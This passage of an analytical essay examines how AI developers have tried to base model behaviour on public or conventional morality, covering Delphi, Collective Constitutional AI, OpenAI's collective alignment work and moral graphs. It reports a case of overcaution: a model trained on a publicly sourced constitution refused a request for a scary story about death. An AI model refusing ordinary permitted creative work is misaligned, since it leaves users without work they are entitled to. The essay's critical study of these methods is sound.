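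Carnegie Council recounts that the institute added a disclaimer within days of the launch, and soon afterwards made visitors accept terms before asking anything. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi was not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions. These warnings are honest, but changing the wording of the answers would have been simpler.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come close to the truth because there is a true weight to estimate. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have answers of this kind, and note that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. A model trained on those people's judgments could present the prejudice as morality. Societies have abandoned such views through argument, and Talat and colleagues fear that an automated verdict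 leaves nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

This is a strong objection to taking moral advice from Delphi, but a much weaker one to using a model to study conventional morality, because an accurate account of a prejudiced community has to include the prejudice. Talat and colleagues accept that a dataset like Norm Bank might be useful for that purpose, provided researchers compare the method with surveys, experiments and fieldwork. Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi mainly with other models and with more crowdworkers.

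Delphi's developers went beyond describing moral judgments and also tested the model for bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and checked whether Delphi agreed with each of the 8,094 resulting statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, and with 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the developers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent, which suggests that Delphi had partly been predicting which rights people have in practice.

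The researchers counted every disagreement as an error. That is right if the aim is a model that respects human rights, but it tests the model against a critical morality. They then had annotators correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from visitors, many about race, gender and other identities, and retrained the model. Disagreement with the rights fell to 0.7 per cent. The corrections still came from annotators, so the new model may well have described their views better. But the researchers had chosen the topics with justice in mind, and mistakes on other topics got less attention.

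Jiang and colleagues argued that a model should combine people's verdicts with principles of justice, as Rawls came to think, and that starting from verdicts at least reduces the researchers' influence. They also cited evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have a good deal in common, in response to the objection that morality is too personal for any machine to learn. This evidence makes it plausible that a model can learn what moral systems share, but it doesn't help with the questions that divide a community.

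LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) make a related criticism of the scores in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. They argue that nobody can build a benchmark, a set of test questions with a measure of success, for whether an AI system is ethical, because researchers would need to know the morally correct answers and the nature of ethics is in dispute. They would rather talk about values, since researchers then have to state whose values they mean.

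Their argument counts against treating 92.8 per cent as a measure of moral correctness. It does not rule out a benchmark for conventional morality, where the correct answer is what a particular group of people think. But researchers have to name the group and sample it properly. When its members disagree, the correct answer is the distribution of their opinions.

### The majority's verdict or the spread of verdicts

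Kierans and colleagues state this task formally. For a moral question *q* and a population *π*, a model should predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the share of the population that would give each judgment *j*. They distinguish this from applying a moral theory correctly, since a model could do either without the other.

Training of the kind Delphi received can preserve disagreement. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators call an act wrong and 30 call it okay, and that the model gives "wrong" a probability of *p*. Its average penalty in training is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.7, so with enough verdicts on each act the model would learn the split. The minority's answer is lost when the developers print only the most likely one. The usual way of scoring models encourages this, because a model that always answers "wrong" matches a randomly chosen annotator 70 per cent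 of the time, while one that answers "wrong" 70 per cent of the time matches only 58 per cent of the time.

In 2025 Giuseppe Russo and colleagues tested whether newer language models could reproduce the split in people's judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models came close to the human distribution when nearly everyone agreed, but did much worse as disagreement grew. Their reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The match improved considerably when the researchers prompted the models with varied sets of values taken from human answers, so the models could produce minority views but did not produce them in the right proportions without such prompts.

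Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked more than 1,200 Americans whether answers from eight models represented their views on contested questions. On average, each model's answers represented fewer than half of the distinct viewpoints. This does not show that the models adopted the majority's view, since a bland answer can also fail to represent people.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compares eleven language models' answers with those of human annotators on 400 Social Chemistry rules, each labelled by 50 people. Using the annotators' gender, age and income, which the dataset's creators supplied, it finds that the models were closer to younger and richer annotators. With 50 people per rule, the margin of error on any one rule is about 14 points, and larger within each group, so the pattern across many rules is more trustworthy than any single result. The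 annotators were all Social Chemistry's workers, so a model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the country's views.

These results limit what an inquirer can learn from a model alone. Its forecasts are most accurate for acts that almost everyone condemns or accepts, and for those Wellington's method of reflection would usually have been enough. For a case like Repouille's, the inquirer would still need a survey.

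## Public input into the rules that AI models follow

Delphi's developers collected verdicts on particular acts and left the model to find patterns in them. Other developers have asked members of the public how a model should behave and used the answers to write or revise its rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes a philosophical case for a similar approach.

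Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, points out that developers can only give a machine beliefs about what is good, not moral truth itself, so they have to choose whose beliefs to use. A community's beliefs might be correct, which would be one reason to choose them. Gabriel thinks the choice could be prudent even if they are wrong, because shared ideals help people cooperate, and a system that respected them would refuse many malicious requests. Moral beliefs also cover things that a single user's wishes may leave out, such as other people's rights, animal welfare, and the claims of people not yet born.

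Gabriel also raises the main objections. A whole society can be wrong, as many past societies were about serious injustices, so tying AI too closely to present-day morality would be a mistake. Some oppressive practices have wide support where they occur. Decent communities disagree with one another, and a single AI system may serve many of them.

Gabriel therefore wanted principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and suggested three ways to find them. Developers could look for principles that people around the world already endorse for their own reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Or they could let people discuss the principles and vote on them. Only the first method looks for standards that people already share, and it may find few. Gabriel cites a review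 by Jobin and colleagues, who found that 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially in what they meant by them.

Seth Baum argued in 2017 that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views must choose whose views to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Gabriel, who cites Baum, doubts that voting procedures can settle these questions. For example, developers cannot put the question of whose views to include to a vote without first deciding who may vote.

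### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. A language model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developers use these choices to train the final model. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had members of the public supply the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

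Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilot studies without this requirement had attracted a lot of spam. The researchers thought the requirement would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product is much less demanding than reading about the technology and talking about it. The participants were probably more interested in AI than the public, and matching by age and income would not correct this.

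Participants used a website called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. This made sense for training a chatbot, but it may have discarded a moral conviction. Some AI systems can now send emails, so whether they should report crimes has become a practical question.

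If all the votes went to the remaining 275 statements, each statement received about 139 votes on average. Even if the participants were a random sample, the margin of error for a typical statement would be about eight percentage points.

### How the votes became a constitution

Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it: *P*(agree | A, *s*) × *P*(agree | B, *s*), where A and B are the groups. This favours statements that both groups like over statements that are popular only overall.

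| Statement | Larger group (65% of people) | Smaller group (35%) | Score | Everyone | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% agree | 86% agree | 0.74 | 86% agree | Yes |
| 2 | 100% agree | 70% agree | 0.70 | 90% agree | No |
| 3 | 78% agree | 95% agree | 0.74 | 84% agree | Yes |

The second statement has the most support overall but fails, because too many people in the smaller group reject it.

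The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. They matched the number of ideas because they wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and the training to work. They did not base the cutoff on a theory of how much agreement makes a standard shared, and they acknowledged that there was no true threshold. As a result, the length of Anthropic's constitution, which the public had not written, determined how much of the public's opinion counted as consensus.

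*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when people who rejected them use it. The scoring partly addresses this objection, since a statement could pass only if at least 72 per cent of each group agreed with it. But this protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. If the members of a small religious community were split between the two groups, a statement that all of them opposed could still pass easily.

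Many of the statements that failed were unpopular, such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the two groups, such as the statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and the statement that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Leaving both out accurately reflected what the participants agreed on, but a model still has to respond when liberty and the common good conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

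The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers gave the final constitution's 75 principles equal weight, although people probably cared about some much more than others. The rewording also turned requirements into quantities to maximise. Someone who thinks an assistant should be respectful may only want it to meet a decent minimum, and may find the most respectful possible answer tiresome.

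### A model that would not tell a scary story

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The other model, whose constitution included the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", declined.

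Most participants probably did not object to ghost stories. They may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens people, but they voted without seeing examples of how a model might apply the rules. Prothro and Grigg found the same problem in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee, where voters endorsed general principles but rejected their applications. Huang and colleagues recognised that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to carry it out, but still suggested that the high level of agreement in their study showed that public participation might transcend partisan divides. This seems premature, since nearly everyone in the 1960 study also agreed that minorities should be free to criticise the majority.

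About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in tests of knowledge and mathematics. It was also more willing to answer some factual questions that the other model treated as controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model said it had no view. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, so these comparisons are the best evidence that the principles made a difference.

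On questions from opinion surveys, the public's model answered slightly less like Americans, by two or three points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, and a person can have firm views about abortion without wanting a chatbot to share them. The rules people choose for a model are therefore poor evidence of the rules by which they judge one another.

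In March 2024 Anthropic said that it had added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, a small change given that the exercise produced 75 principles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that major AI companies have explored such methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the public's constitution with one the company wrote, and argues that Anthropic's own researchers had shown that democratic input works. The researchers showed that a model trained this way can be useful and less biased, but not that it behaves as the public would want in particular cases.

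### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that began with particular cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings, without having to read the Spec.

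OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed with it most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, as a measure in OpenAI's follow-up study did, tossing a coin would have scored 50 per cent. The model had also learned from data about human preferences before it applied the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced its rankings. It may partly have picked answers that people tend to like, regardless of the Spec. The researchers could have checked this by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec. If people still agreed with the model 80 per cent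 of the time, the result would be very weak evidence about whether they agree with OpenAI's rules.

The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. In one method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and tested whether a new rule would bring the Spec closer to people's preferences. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

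According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants wanted the models to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product development.

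The first refusal is reasonable, because a participant who ranks four versions of a campaign letter is thinking about one letter, while the company has to consider what happens if anyone can order a million of them. In Hamilton County, Ohio, people's general support for three-strikes laws hid exceptions that they made when judging particular offenders. Here, judging a particular case can hide a danger that appears only when many cases get the same verdict. An inquirer should therefore show respondents both the case and the policy it would fall under.

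OpenAI changed its position on erotica within two months. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that, after a public backlash, the company's chief executive defended the decision to allow it. The participants had wanted this change, but it is unclear whether their opinion influenced the decision. Their support also does not show that they approved of erotica, since people may tolerate what they think is wrong, as in the Canadian obscenity cases.

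### Good answers and moral answers

People can prefer an answer because it is kinder or because it is shorter. To learn why participants ranked answers as they did, OpenAI's researchers also asked them to rate possible criteria for a good answer, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do), and to add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. They also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

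In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn the manager about legal penalties, avoid repeating the stereotype, and point out the business advantages of women in leadership. They also favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which are hard to combine. The short list includes neither. Someone who read only that list could conclude that participants thought discrimination was unwise and perhaps unfair, but would not learn that they wanted the model to call it wrong.

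The ratings measure how much people care about a criterion, not whether they consider it a moral matter. The public constitution of 2023 also doesn't separate moral rules from other preferences. It tells a model to avoid endorsing torture and slavery, but also to be creative, convenient and "as smart as possible", even though a chatbot doesn't wrong anybody by being uncreative.

A version of Turiel's question about permission could help separate these criteria. Researchers could ask participants whether it would be acceptable for a company's model to write dull poems if the company had openly announced that it would, and then ask the same question about lying to users about their health. Most people would probably say that the announcement makes the dull poems acceptable but not the lies. The test would be especially useful for rules that have no close human equivalent, such as the rule that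 an AI must always identify itself as one. People have had little time to develop shared standards on such subjects, so many of their answers may be first impressions.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that the principles in a constitution are too vague to guide a model, and that two people may vote for the same statement but mean different things by it. One of their examples is unfair, because they list "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values that Collective Constitutional AI found, while Huang and colleagues list nearly the same statement among those that failed for lack of agreement. But their criticism applies to some principles that passed, such as the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

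In one study, a language model interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three deliberately divisive prompts. In one prompt, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The model asked each participant what matters in responding to her, and what they had paid attention to when they made important choices of their own.

The researchers wanted only considerations that people care about for their own sake. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant to reconnect in with an old friend. Looking for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation shows something that they value, while needing the restaurant to be open is only a practical condition. The language model wrote each participant's considerations on what the researchers call a values card.

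The cards can separate values that a single word would combine. Three people might all say that they value honesty, but one person's card could be about matching claims to the evidence, another's about wording things so that the listener does not misunderstand, and a third's about speaking from the heart even when it is difficult. All three would vote for a constitution that said "be honest", but that rule would not specify what each of them meant.

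Participants then looked at pairs of cards and said which was wiser for the situation in the prompt. The researchers took a person to consider one value wiser than another if, after learning to choose by the first, the person no longer needed the second. This could be because the first makes clear what was really important about the second, or balances it against other concerns. The researchers combined these judgments into a moral graph, a network in which each link runs from one value to a wiser one in a particular context.

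Values cards and the links between them are a good answer to the problem of abstraction. A card is more specific than a principle but can guide more than one verdict, and each link records the context in which people compared two values. The drawback is that researchers must either conduct new interviews for each kind of situation or assume that a value people chose for one situation also suits another. The study covered three prompts and left training a model for future work.

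### Common values and wise ones

A moral graph is less suited to describing conventional morality. Suppose 70 of 100 participants think that the girl should talk to someone with more life experience, 25 think that she should make up her own mind without pressure, and 5 have a third value that reconciles the two. If most people who see the third value judge it wiser, it rises to the top of the graph, although only 5 people held it when they came to the interview.

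Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately avoided averaging people's values or picking the most popular ones, because they thought this would ignore what people learn from experience. They report that the values of women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top of the moral graph, even though nobody had named these women as experts. Jerome Frank had wanted courts to consult "ethical leaders" in cases like Repouille's, and the moral graph could let the public choose such leaders for their values instead of their reputation.

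But people who recognise a value as wiser may not live by it afterwards. Bohm's students changed their opinions about the death penalty during his course and mostly changed them back within a few years. An inquirer who wants to know people's current standards should report how many held each value before they saw anyone else's. Judgments about which values are wiser are still useful as evidence of the ideals people admire, which Hart counted as part of a community's morality.

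The graph leaves out much of what people condemn. If a participant says that abortion is murder, the interviewer asks about choices the participant has made in their own life. The researchers regard such slogans as ideological and hope to replace them with something more personal. The resulting card might say that the girl should find people who can give her perspective. That could help a model write a kind reply, but it omits the participant's belief that abortion is wrong. Wellington needed to know about that belief, and the girl's neighbours may act on it. Dworkin excluded some of the public's opinions too, but he would have counted this one if the participant could give sincere and consistent reasons for it.

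Nearly nine in ten participants said that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if other participants did not vote their value the wisest. These figures are encouraging for a developer who wants people to accept the result, but they are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because few people would reject a well-written account of what they care about.

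### Users, citizens or humanity

A company that surveys its users learns what its customers want, but its models also affect people who never use them. If a manager who hopes not to hire certain women asks a model for advice, those women have a stake in the answer but are not part of the conversation.

Surveying a country's citizens would include those women. This approach suits a service that operates in one country, but AI companies apply their rules far more widely. Huang and colleagues cautioned that the principles of American adults are unlikely to reflect those of other publics.

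OpenAI's study came closer to a representative sample of humanity, but was still far from one. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and all of them could read English. An average of about 17 people rated the criteria for each prompt. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help explaining the family's beliefs about being gay to a child. The short list of criteria includes affirming that same-sex relationships are morally as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some of the participants lived in Kenya, where surveys have found that a large majority of people would reject this.

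There may be good reasons for a model to affirm a moral view that people disagree about, but they would have to come from critical morality, because even a perfect sample of humanity would show only the disagreement. OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting a different perspective. This would represent moral disagreement better than a global average. But developers would have to make Baum's three choices again for every set, and they would face Gabriel's objection that some communities widely support oppressive practices.

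### Who has the final say

By 2026 OpenAI was saying that its models should follow a chain of command, which is a different aim from alignment with a community's morality. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's instructions rank above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions rank above those of users. OpenAI does not want the models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

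In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would disapprove of the business, and some would say so to a friend who proposed it. OpenAI therefore holds its models to a different standard from the one these people apply to each other. One argument for this is that a friend's disapproval is one opinion among many, whereas a popular model would repeat the same disapproval to everyone who asked. But OpenAI still makes moral decisions when it chooses which rules users cannot override, such as those against helping to cause serious physical harm.

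Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes. The public can influence the rules but not overrule the company, as the decisions about political content and erotica showed.

Anthropic gave common morality a more direct role in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks the models to keep a strong default towards norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying. The models are also meant to check their own moral reasoning against these norms and treat a serious conflict as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Neither Anthropic nor Wellington needed a survey to know that people oppose murder. Checking against shared norms will help less on questions such as abortion, where the models cannot find one.

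*Living constitutions* (November 2026) proposes giving the public a larger role in setting the rules for models that governments commission for their own countries. Members of the public would help draft a constitution, then repeatedly test, criticise and revise it. According to the paper, a public mandate gives such a project a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. Repeated testing could also catch mistakes like the refusal to tell a scary story, because people would see a principle's effects before settling on it. Officials would still have to decide whom to invite, what to ask them, and how much agreement to require, but voters could remove a government that decided badly.
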